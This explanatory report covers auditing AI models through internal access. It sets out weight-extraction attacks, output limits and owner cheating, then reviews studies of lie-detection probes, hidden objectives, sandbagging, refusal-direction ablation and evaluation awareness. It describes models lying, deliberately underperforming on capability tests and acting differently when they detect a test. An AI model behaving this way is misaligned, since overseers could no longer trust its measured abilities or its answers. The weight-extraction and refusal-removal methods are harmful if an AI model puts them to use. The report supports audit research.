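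An inspector who can edit activations doesn't need the algebra. If the edit replaces $x$ with a vector that has a 1 in the first place and zeros everywhere else, the output is the first column of $W$, and moving the 1 to the second place gives the second column. A prompt of 8,192 tokens has room for all the columns, so one run returns the entire matrix. The inspector chose the inputs, so they only have to download the outputs, which total 470 megabytes.

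This request makes one edit and saves one value, using only permitted operations. It would also pass a rule against saving both the input and the output of a matrix, because it saves only the output. Restricting the language limits what the code can do to the server, but an inspector can still get the weights from the results.

### What a one-gigabyte limit allows

An output limit works on the results directly. At two bytes a number, the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, so an inspector who may take away 1 gigabyte in total gets less than 1% of that volume. For honest work, the same gigabyte holds

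$$\frac{10^9}{8{,}192 \times 2} \approx 61{,}000$$

activation vectors. That covers one layer over about 45,000 words of text, or all 80 layers over roughly one page. It is plenty for training a probe on a layer the inspector has already picked, but not for downloading every layer over a large set of conversations to see what turns up.

The gigabyte has to be a total for the whole inspection. If every request came with a new gigabyte, 140 requests would be enough to download the whole model. Inspectors can also pool their allowances, so the owner has to count what all of them download together. The owner must also count printed text and error messages as well as saved values, since code can put numbers into any of them. The counter has to run outside the process that runs the inspector's code, because otherwise a Python program might send out data without it being counted.

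Some inspections could work with a much smaller limit. A simple probe for this model has 8,192 weights and one offset, about 16 kilobytes, so a 1-megabyte limit would let an inspector export 60 of them. But a row of $W$ also has 8,192 numbers, so code could return a row labeled as a probe, and the owner would have trouble telling the difference by looking at the numbers. The small limit still works, because a thief would need 28,672 of these false probes to get one matrix.

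The owner can't judge how valuable data is from the number of bytes. A 1-gigabyte limit makes it impractical to copy the model, but it leaves room for two complete matrices of this size and a great deal of knowledge about how the model works. An inspector who wants to learn how to get round a safeguard, one of the risks Charnock and colleagues list, may need only a few kilobytes.

### What the precautions cost in evidence

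The easiest precaution is to remove commands that read the weights, though an inspector then can't compare the weights of two versions of a model to find where later training changed it. The matrix example is a reason to also block access to points inside each layer and expose only the main hidden state, as vLLM-Lens does. A whole layer includes attention and other nonlinear steps, so an inspector can't recover its weights with one matrix inversion, although someone with enough data could train an imitation of the layer. This restriction would also block access to most of the places that Pettyjohn and colleagues read in their study.

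Another precaution is to return aggregates, such as averages or a probe's accuracy, and keep the raw vectors on the server. This saves a lot of output. Ten thousand vectors from the 70-billion-parameter model come to 164 megabytes, and their average is 16 kilobytes. Aggregates can still give away individual vectors, though. Suppose an inspector asks for the average $m_n$ over $n$ texts and then for the average $m_{n-1}$ with the last text left out. The vector for that text is

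$$v_n = n\,m_n - (n-1)\,m_{n-1}$$

if the server gives the averages to enough decimal places. Rounding them makes this harder, and so does refusing requests that overlap too closely with earlier ones.

Aggregates have a worse problem when the inspector distrusts the owner, who could make up a figure such as 93% accuracy. The inspector can at least check raw vectors against one another, but can't do this with a single number. An inspector who has only aggregates also can't go back to the raw data to investigate an odd result or test a later idea.

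One compromise is to have the owner report the probe's score for each of 10,000 texts, which takes only 20 kilobytes, before the inspector picks 100 of the texts at random and asks for their raw vectors. If the owner had altered 5% of the scores, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%.$$

For every score altered in the sample, the owner would also have to invent a vector that produces it. This makes cheating harder but not impossible. The sample uses 1.6 megabytes of the inspector's allowance.

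Human review protects against requests that an automatic check would miss. But it is slow, and research on a model's internals often takes many small experiments, each based on the last. Reviewers can also be fooled, since a program that steals weights can look like one that trains a probe. Review also poses a risk to the inspector, because an owner could reject an inconvenient test and call it a security risk. The owner and inspector could agree on the grounds for refusal in advance and have a third party settle disputes.

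Logs help with those disputes if the owner and the inspector each keep a copy of every request, result and refusal. This stops the owner from denying that it refused a test, or the inspector from denying that it asked for a suspicious amount of data. A third party with access to the model could also rerun a request from the log. The log records only what each side sent, so it doesn't show on its own that the server ran the code it received.

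### The owner can read the test

The owner can read any code that runs on their machine. The short program that turned "truth" into "lie" reveals the prompt, the layer and the three neurons. A request to train a lie probe would reveal all the example lies and truths, and the layer where the inspector expects to find the difference.

An inspector's private test library would end up on the owner's server however the code is packed. Cloudpickle normally sends a function from an installed module by reference, according to its documentation, so the server needs its own copy of the module. The alternative is to send the module's code by value, inside the request. NDIF's January 2026 notes describe a new command for doing this with a researcher's local modules, which is convenient for academics whose experiments depend on a file of helper functions.

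A cooperative owner who sees the inspector's tests may point out that the inspector has misread the model's layout. A dishonest owner would know what a substitute model has to hide. It could also train the real model against the inspector's probe, so that the probe stops working but the behaviour remains. Human review and shared logs make this easier because both show the tests to the owner's staff.

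Petals, the volunteer network that NDIF outperformed, was slow in the tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues because it transfers hidden states. Those transfers also let an inspector run code on their own machine instead of sending it to the owner. The owner would see the prompts and which layer's vectors the inspector downloaded, but not the probe. An edit would be harder to hide, because the inspector has to send the changed vector $h'$ back to the owner, who can subtract the original $h$ to find exactly what changed.

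To keep its test secret, the inspector has to download raw activation vectors and train the probe on its own machines. Downloading 10,000 vectors uses 164 megabytes of the one-gigabyte output allowance, while training the probe on the server would use 16 kilobytes. A stricter output limit therefore gives the inspector more reason to send code to the server, which reveals more of the test.

Inspectors can also mix real tests with decoys. If only one of 20 experiments matters and the owner doesn't know which, the owner has to prepare for all of them, but the inspector has to run all 20. Alternatively, the inspector can withhold the tests until the owner has handed over a commitment to the weights. It is then too late for the owner to retrain the model in response to the tests, provided the inspector can check that the committed model is the one being run. Secure hardware could in principle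 run the code without showing it to the owner.

Without such hardware, an inspector should treat a test as public once the owner has run it. The results may be valid for the version tested, but the owner can train the next version to pass.

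## How much access to hidden layers improves an audit

Every layer an owner opens to an inspector makes the weights easier to copy, so it matters how much evidence each layer adds. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this for three audit tasks. Access to hidden layers barely helped with the fairness task, but it helped more than anything else with detecting swapped answers and detecting lies. However, the lie detector lost most of its accuracy on other kinds of lies.

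### Trading access against queries

Goyal and colleagues varied three resources together: the auditor's access to the model, the number of queries the auditor can make, and computing power, which they measure by the number of parameters in the auditor's probe. At the lowest level of access, the auditor sees only the model's output. The next level adds the scores or probabilities behind the output, and each level after that adds one hidden layer, starting near the output and working back towards the input.

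They trained a probe for every combination of the three and tested it on examples not used in training. When access went up a level, they froze the parts of the probe already trained and added a new part for the new layer. They ran each combination 64 times with different random choices.

The score for two of the tasks is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen bad case (such as a lie) above a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

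They present the results as level curves, which work like the contour lines on a map. Each curve joins combinations of resources that achieve the same score. If $P(\ell, n, p)$ is the best score with access level $\ell$, $n$ queries and $p$ probe parameters, then the curve for a score $c$ at a fixed probe size is

$$\{(\ell, n) : P(\ell, n, p) = c\}.$$

The auditor can make up for less access with more queries where a curve slopes, but more access doesn't improve the audit where the curve is parallel to the access axis.

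In the lie-detection tests on Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, for example, 3,000 conversations with no hidden layers gave an average AUROC of 0.88, and 180 conversations with one hidden layer gave the same score. For Llama 3.3 70B, more conversations did not make up for having no hidden layers within the range tested. The score was 0.92 with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers, and 0.94 with 100 conversations and one hidden layer.

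A real auditor can't draw these curves, because that requires every level of access and the right answers. The curves are also only a lower bound, since a better method might get more out of the same access. This second limit matters a lot for the lie-detection results.

### Estimating a fairness gap

The first task concerns a classifier that makes yes-or-no decisions about people in two groups. The fairness gap is the difference between its average decisions:

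$$\Delta = \left|\,\text{average decision for group 1} - \text{average decision for group 0}\,\right|$$

A lender's model that approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other has a gap of 0.15.

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, each with five inputs and three hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons. To get a wide range of gaps, they rewarded a large gap in some classifiers during training and penalised it in others. The probe then estimated the gap of an unseen classifier from 4 to 100 queries, half from each group.

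More access to hidden layers reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10.

This makes sense because the gap is defined by the outputs, which the auditor can already see. The main difficulty is the small sample, and access to hidden layers doesn't enlarge it. If the auditor subtracts one group's average from the other's, with $m$ queries per group and approval rates near one half, the standard error is about $\sqrt{0.5/m}$. That is 0.5 with two queries per group and 0.1 with 50.

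Larger probes help partly because of the design. With 100 queries, the probe takes in 5,450 numbers, and the smallest probes had layers only one neuron wide. An auditor who just subtracts the averages doesn't need a probe.

### An answer to a different question

In the second task, the auditor sends an input $x$, but a dishonest owner runs the model on some other input $\tilde{x}$ and returns that result. A lender could do this to make its model seem to approve an applicant it actually rejects. Because the result comes from the declared model, a check on which network ran would not detect the substitution.

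Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers for this task. For each $x$, they looked for a similar input on which the classifier made the opposite decision with about the same confidence. When they took the nearest input with the opposite decision without matching the confidence, its score was usually close to zero, and an auditor who could see the score caught the swap almost every time.

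With the more careful swaps, the average results were:

| What the auditor sees | Effect on AUROC |
|---|---|
| The decision only | about 0.50, the same as guessing |
| Also the score behind it | +0.08 |
| Also the last hidden layer | +0.06 |
| Also the middle hidden layer | almost nothing |
| Also the first hidden layer | +0.05 |

The average is roughly 0.69, which is far from proof that an owner cheated, but it includes probes trained on a single query per classifier, which had almost no chance of working. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, while larger probes rarely did.

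A bare yes or no could belong to either input, so it tells the auditor nothing without some knowledge of the classifier. The first hidden layer is more useful because the classifier computes it directly from the input:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Later layers keep what the decision needs and can lose the rest. An auditor who knew $W_1$ and $b_1$ could calculate $h_1$ for their own $x$ and compare it with what came back. The probe didn't know them, and had to judge each response separately on a classifier it had never seen. A remote inspector who studies one model for weeks should be able to do better, especially with some answers known to be honest.

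Goyal and colleagues argue that an owner would find it harder to fake many layers of activations than to flip one output. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, because their dishonest owner returned genuine activations from the wrong input instead of inventing them.

### Detecting lies about simple facts

The third task used four open language models: Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (27 billion), Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion). The conversations came from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies that Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues published in 2025 to test lie detectors.

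In the part used for training, a user asks whether a statement is true, such as "Bishkek is a city." A hidden instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. In one lie, Llama describes Bishkek as a traditional Kyrgyz dish. A wrong answer counts as a lie only if the model gets the same statement right when not told to deceive. Each model had about 450 statements and just over 5,000 conversations.

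The probe received the question and the reply, but not the hidden instruction. At the next level of access, it also received eight numbers summarising the token probabilities. Later levels added hidden layers, starting 97% of the way through the model, with each layer's activations averaged over the reply. The table gives the mean AUROC for the largest probes, first with 100 conversations and then with 3,000.

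| Model | Reply text | Plus probabilities | Plus one hidden layer | Plus six hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.61 → 0.80 | 0.69 → 0.88 | 0.85 → 0.96 | 0.90 → 0.99 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.79 → 0.93 | 0.79 → 0.93 | 0.93 → 0.98 | 0.94 → 0.99 |
| Llama 70B | 0.69 → 0.88 | 0.73 → 0.92 | 0.94 → 0.98 | 0.95 → 0.99 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.70 → 0.86 | 0.70 → 0.88 | 0.98 → 1.00 | 0.98 → 1.00 |

On average, the first hidden layer added 0.13, and each later one added 0.01 or less. The benefit was smaller when the auditor had more data. For the largest probes, it fell from about 0.20 with 100 conversations to 0.08 with 3,000. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035, and plain logistic regression did about as well as the best neural probes.

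If these results held generally, a cautious owner could give auditors access to one late layer and keep the others closed. For Llama 70B, one averaged vector for each of 3,000 conversations comes to about 49 megabytes, which fits easily within a one-gigabyte output limit.

However, the comparison makes black-box auditing look weaker than it is. The probe received the text only as a scrambled summary of word frequencies. The lies in this task are false statements about well-known facts, so a good language model or a person with an encyclopaedia could catch most of them from the text alone. The 0.13 is therefore an advantage over a very limited form of black-box auditing.

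The token probabilities had a similar handicap, because Goyal and colleagues gave the probe only eight summary numbers. A model's full list of scores at each token contains nearly everything in its final hidden vector, since $W_U$ converts that vector into the scores. An owner who released the full lists might therefore provide much of the same benefit without giving access to any hidden layer, although the lists would reveal more about $W_U$.

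### When the model tells a different kind of lie

Goyal and colleagues then tested the probes, without retraining, on three other parts of Liars' Bench. In the "convincing game", a model claims a trait that contradicts how it normally describes itself. In the other two, a user states a harmful purpose and then asks about a hazardous multiple-choice question. The model lies in one by denying that it knows the answer, and in the other by choosing a different letter from the one it normally gives.

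Average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones. The results below are for 3,000 conversations and all hidden layers. Dashes mark combinations with no data.

| New kind of lie | Llama 70B | Mistral 24B | Qwen 72B | Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the opposite trait | 0.81 | – | – | 0.79 |
| Denies knowing the answer | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.87 | – |
| Same, compared only with honest denials | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.62 | – |
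| Chooses a different letter | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.74 | – |

Qwen's score of 0.87 overstates how well the probe detects lies. Every lie in that set is a denial, while many of the honest replies are "yes" answers, so a probe can score well just by distinguishing denials from other replies. The score dropped to 0.62 when all the replies were denials.

More access sometimes made lie detection worse. On the letter-choosing lies, Llama's AUROC was 0.57 when the probe had the text and probabilities, and 0.49 once it had all the hidden layers. Mistral's fell from 0.56 to 0.47. With every layer open, increasing the data from 300 conversations to 3,000 also lowered the average score on new lies from 0.70 to 0.67, although it raised the score on familiar lies.

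An auditor might never notice this, because the available test is usually more lies of the same kind, and the probe keeps improving on those. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes partly learned to recognise the hidden instruction to deceive. That instruction is part of the model's input, so the model's activations can carry traces of it. A model that lies without being told to wouldn't have those traces.

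Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found an even worse failure with Mistral 24B. They tested a logistic-regression probe on models denying hazardous knowledge, using a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. Its AUROC was 0.13, which means it usually gave honest replies higher lie scores than lies. At the standard threshold, it caught almost none of the lies.

They also trained a new probe on half of the same set, using activations recorded after a follow-up question, and it scored 0.95 on the other half. So the activations did differ between lies and honest replies, but the first probe relied on the wrong difference. Some of the new probe's score may again come from telling denials apart from admissions. An auditor would have been wrong here to treat a probe's failure to find something as evidence that it isn't there, as Casper and colleagues had suggested auditors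 could.

The best layer also changed with the type of lie, so an owner who gives auditors access to only one layer may choose the wrong one. For the letter-choosing lies, the logistic probe scored 0.64 a fifth of the way through the model and 0.31 at two-thirds. For the convincing game, the deeper layer was better.

### What a probe can certify

These results make an alarm from a probe more useful than the absence of one. After an alarm, the inspector can read the conversation and investigate. No alarm could mean that the model is honest, or that it is telling a kind of lie the probe hasn't learned to detect. To rule out the second, the inspector would need examples of the lies they are worried about, which they don't have.

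It is hard even to collect reliable examples of lying. A model trained to call the sky green might believe it, or might repeat it without believing anything, and in neither case would it be lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, examined seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. They also report wrong labels in Liars' Bench's harmful-purpose questions, which may explain part of the poor transfer there.

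Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, built 13 models to get round this problem. One model assumes the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. When it translates into French, it uses the feminine forms. The team kept only examples in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

The scores here are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly cleared, so guessing gives 0.5. An existing type of probe scored 0.85 when ordinary models lied on instruction, but 0.52 on the models trained to lie. A new probe that reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65 between the same two groups. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, though the choice of examples favored it.

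The first probe's AUROC on the trained models was still 0.75, meaning it ranked a lie above an honest reply about three times in four. But Cooney and colleagues had set its alarm threshold using ordinary chatbot replies, and that threshold was wrong for these models. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but the problem affects any inspector who has to give a yes-or-no answer.

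Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors could be useful alongside other audit tools, but they don't think current ones can support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with 95% confidence. They also didn't test a model trained to evade the probes, which a dishonest owner would have a strong incentive to build.

The latest results are more encouraging. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, covering many ways of lying. Their most powerful probe combines six layers and many tokens. They tested it on two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, though one of them did have it. With the written reasoning removed, the probe distinguished the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

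Nobody could have done this from the text, because the same denial was true for one model and false for the other, so it is much better evidence for the value of internal access than the lies about Bishkek. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that Cooney's group had found probes ineffective in this setting, so poor transfer may be due in large part to narrow training data and simple probes. But researchers had deliberately trained the hidden goals into the models, and a goal that emerged by accident in a company's own training might look different. Most of the training conversations are also artificial, and only 5.5% include any reasoning.

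Internal access added little where the text did contain useful evidence. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested agents that secretly worked on a side task. Their best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one benchmark, compared with 0.977 for the best language model reading the agents' actions. The probes' main advantage there was that they are far cheaper to run than a language model monitor.

### Searching for a hidden objective

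All of these probes look for something the auditor has already defined, but auditors often don't know what to look for. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) recreated this problem as a game in which teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with access to the weights and training data found the objective, and the team limited to an API did not.

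The successful team had the training data as well as the weights, so its result doesn't show how much the weights contributed. An inspector might discover what a model learned to pursue by searching the training data, without looking at any activations. A remote inspector who can run experiments on the model but can't search its training data has less access than that team had.

The game also didn't test for false alarms. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that their game, unlike the earlier one, included harmless models designed to look suspicious. A team that knows there is something to find can keep searching until it finds it, but a real inspector also has to be able to conclude that a model is harmless.

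*AuditBench* (2026) extended the idea to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent tried to identify each model's behaviour over several rounds of questions and tests. The agent worked with different sets of tools, from prompting techniques to methods for reading the model's internals, and did best with black-box tools that helped it question the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues likewise read the benchmark as a case where white-box methods failed to help an auditing agent.

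This finding doesn't overturn the earlier result. The agent may be better at asking questions than at interpreting activations, and skilled people might get more out of the same tools. But the finding does show that how much internal access helps depends on the auditor's ability to use it. An inspector negotiating with an owner should therefore be able to name the experiment that needs the hidden layers, and shouldn't give up time for ordinary questioning to get access to them.

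### Honesty and ability

Lying and pursuing a hidden goal are dispositions, or what a model tends to do in certain situations. None of these studies measures a model's capabilities, which an agreement between companies or states might limit instead. For example, an agreement might limit a model's ability to break into computer networks above a certain difficulty. A perfect lie detector could establish that a model is honest without showing whether it can break into those networks.

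When a model hides what it can do, evidence that it is lying is also some evidence of its abilities. Suppose a model says it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question, and a reliable probe of its activations marks the reply as a lie. The inspector learns that the model probably knows that one answer. But carrying out an attack could take hundreds of steps, and the probe doesn't show how many of them the model could complete.

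Sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, raises the same problem. In Taylor and colleagues' game, a team tried to pick out the models that were hiding ability and couldn't do so reliably, even with probes. Even a correct detection wouldn't show how much ability a model was hiding. If a model solves 40% of the test problems and a probe correctly shows that it is holding back, the inspector knows that 40% is too low, but the true figure could be 45% or 95%.

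To find out what a model can do, the inspector has to get it to perform as well as it can and then measure the result. Internal access can help because it lets the inspector change the model as well as read it, by steering its activations or fine-tuning it.

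## Steering and removing the refusal direction

Companies train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, which can hide what the models are able to do. A model that refuses every question on a hacking test scores zero, whether it knows nothing about hacking or is an expert.

An inspector who can change activations can try to switch off the refusals and rerun the test. If the model then breaks into the network, it already had the ability. If it fails, there are several possible explanations, and the owner may be responsible for some of them.

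### Asking the owner for a version that doesn't refuse

Developers can get past refusals more simply by using a "helpful-only model", which *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) describes as a version without the safety measures that ideally shows everything the model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that a helpful-only variant did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1 in a simulated covert influence campaign.

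A helpful-only model is a second model with its own weights, so an inspector who uses one has to trust the owner not to supply a weak one. Removing the refusals from the declared model avoids that particular swap.

Some refusals come from a separate classifier, which a developer may run to block dangerous questions and send back a standard reply. Editing the model's activations won't affect that classifier, so the owner has to turn it off.

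Refusals can also spoil experiments that don't involve an untrustworthy owner. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers removed some of the weights from models to see which abilities would disappear. Some of the resulting models refused almost every request involving harmful content, even those to recognise or explain it. The researchers couldn't tell whether these models had lost those abilities or still had them behind a "refusal gate".

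### The difference between two averages

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the internal difference between requests a model refuses and requests it answers. They recorded activations for harmful and harmless requests, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other:

$$d = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad r = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

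The vector $d$ points from the average harmless request to the average harmful one. Dividing it by its length gives $r$, which has the same direction and a length of 1.

There are two things to do with such a direction. Steering adds some amount $\alpha$ of it to an activation $h$, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way:

$$h' = h + \alpha r$$

Ablation removes whatever amount of the direction $h$ already contains:

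$$h' = h - r\,(r \cdot h)$$

The dot product $r \cdot h$ multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results. It measures how far $h$ extends along $r$.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were $(7, 5)$ for harmful requests and $(4, 1)$ for harmless ones. Then $d = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $r = (0.6, 0.8)$. Take a request with the activation $h = (10, 5)$:

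$$r \cdot h = 0.6 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 5 = 10$$

$$h' = (10, 5) - 10 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (4, -3)$$

The new vector has no component along $r$, since $0.6 \times 4 - 0.8 \times 3 = 0$. The part at right angles to $r$ is unchanged. Removing one direction here leaves only one of two dimensions, but an activation in Llama 3.1 8B would keep 4,095 of its 4,096.

The example also shows how ablation can do damage. The average harmless request has $r \cdot h = 3.2$, and ablation sets this to zero as well, so even on a harmless request the edited model is working with values that may be unusual.

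On a system like NDIF, a getter would read $h$ and a setter would write $h'$ back. The formula needs only multiplication and subtraction, so a short list of permitted operations could cover it. Arditi and colleagues show that a permanent change to the weights has the same effect, but an owner has good reason to prefer the temporary edit, because it ends with the request and leaves behind no copy of the model that never refuses. During the request, however, the inspector does have a model that never refuses. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator with a helpful-only model could use it to help with a real cyberattack, and an inspector could misuse an edited model in the same way.

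### Thirteen chat models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing one direction from each model made them refuse less often and give unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga because it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

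These edits switched refusal off and on, so the direction does affect whether the model refuses, which a probe alone couldn't have shown.

The edit did little harm to most general abilities. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for the largest model of each family. ARC tests school science, GSM8K tests maths word problems, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods.

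| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Removing the refusal direction lowered TruthfulQA scores every time. Arditi and colleagues point out that the benchmark includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss.

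On a different set of 159 harmful requests in the same paper, the edited Llama 2 70B complied with 4.4% when given its default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text) and 62.9% without it. For Qwen 72B, the prompt made almost no difference (78.0% with it and 79.2% without). This matters for remote inspection because an owner who quietly added a system prompt could make a successful edit look like a failure.

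Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof and say it may not carry over to larger or proprietary models. They also aren't sure what the direction represents. It might be "harm" or "danger", which might then lead the model to refuse.

### Separating "will not" from "cannot"

Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, used ablation to separate the two. They wanted examples of SQL injection, a common flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into a database, to train software that finds such flaws. They gave safe database programs to three sizes of a Qwen coding model and asked for versions with the flaw. Three scanning tools checked the results, and two of the researchers read every program a tool had flagged.

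Each model tried 20 longer web programs and 50 short snippets, three times each. Each cell gives the result for the longer programs, then for the snippets.

| Model size | Refused before the edit | Succeeded before | Succeeded after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0%, 7% | 32%, 50% | 25%, 48% |
| 7 billion | 73%, 5% | 22%, 94% | 90%, 89% |
| 14 billion | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 88%, 97% |

Before the edit, the largest model seemed the least capable of the three. Afterwards, it did about as well as the 7-billion-parameter model on the longer programs and better on the snippets. The smallest model had hardly refused anything, so it gained nothing from the edit. When the smallest model failed, it often copied the safe program and added a comment, or changed the wrong part.

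The 7-billion-parameter model allows a rough check on whether the edit only removed refusals. Before the edit, it answered 16 of its 60 attempts at the longer programs, and 13 of those answers (81%) had the flaw. After the edit, its success rate was 90%. Since the first figure is based on only 16 answers, the two are close enough to suggest that the edited model handled the refused programs the same way it already handled the others.

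Carleo and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound on ability, which seems right. But inserting one well-known flaw is easy, and planning and carrying out an attack would be a much harder test for a model.

### More than one direction

Later work has complicated the idea of a single refusal direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusals of requests about crime or hate speech, requests that were incomplete, and requests for something the model is unable to do.

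They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Typical pairs scored 0.4 to 0.6, and several were close to 0. Yet adding any of the 11 had nearly the same effect. At the strength they chose for Gemma 2 9B, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse, for example with a moral judgement or a remark that it isn't human.

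Removing a direction gave much less uniform results. The figures here are the shares of refused harmful requests that the model stopped refusing:

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one kind of refusal | 1% to 74% | 14% to 39% | 0% to 14% |
| From a mixture of all 11 kinds | 87% | 70% | 81% |

An inspector who tried only one of the single directions on Gemma would have seen almost no effect and might have decided that its refusals were impossible to remove. The mixed direction removed most of them. (Joad and colleagues also write that removing a safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to square with the low figures in their own table.)

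*Minionese* (2026) summarises two other revisions from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions, which they call concept cones, that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model can still represent a request as harmful after it stops refusing. This could matter for a capability test if the model gives weaker answers to such requests.

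The most important revision concerns reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Many of today's leading models work this way, but all 13 in the original study were older chat models that didn't. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters and found that the chain of thought influences whether the model refuses, so the decision isn't always complete when the answer begins. Ablation made all four models comply more often, but it worked less reliably than it had on chat models.

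### How much ability the edit destroys

Yamaguchi and colleagues also found that ablation typically lowered their models' scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%, so a model that had scored 60 would drop to between 42 and 57. An inspector who measured a model's hacking ability after ablation could badly underestimate it.

Other studies found smaller losses. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), researchers removed the refusal direction from six models and, as a control, separately removed a random direction. Qwen3-32B's score on 1,000 MMLU questions changed the most. It was 74.7% unedited, 72.6% without the refusal direction and 74.8% without the random one. Both edits changed the other five models' scores by less than a percentage point.

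*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that removing several directions with NNsight left MMLU scores mostly stable. The exception was Qwen 3 14B, whose score dropped for reasons the researchers couldn't explain.

Carleo and colleagues accepted an edited model only if it still handled harmless text about as well as the original. They also used the KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing has changed, to measure how far the edit had shifted the model's output probabilities. Their models scored between 1.39 and 1.57. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), which uses the popular name for this way of removing refusals, selected edits that scored no more than 0.1. The two studies may have used different texts, and the edit is meant to change the model in some way, but the gap is still a reason to doubt that valid Python code is a strict enough test for damage.

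MMLU isn't very strict either, because each question needs only one letter. Small losses add up over a long attack. Suppose a task has 200 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish with probability

$$0.99^{200} \approx 13\%.$$

If the edit reduces the model's success rate on each step from 99% to 98%, its probability of completing all 200 steps falls from $0.99^{200} \approx 13\%$ to $0.98^{200} \approx 2\%$. The edit has then removed most of the ability the inspector wanted to measure. Inspectors should therefore test the edited model on harmless tasks of about the same length and difficulty as the dangerous ones, such as repairing a large program.

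### Steering a model that suspects a test

A model can also recognise that it is being tested, which AI companies call evaluation awareness, and hide what it does. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report warns that a model might deliberately underperform on a dangerous-capability test, either because a person told it to or by its own choice.

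Anthropic has tried steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less aware that it is being tested. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the researchers took directions from internal features associated with evaluations, and from contrasts such as stating that the scenario is fictional versus real. They then steered the model along those directions. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that in longer audit conversations and in "honeypots" (scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave), the steered model mentioned being in a test less often and sometimes gave more misaligned responses.

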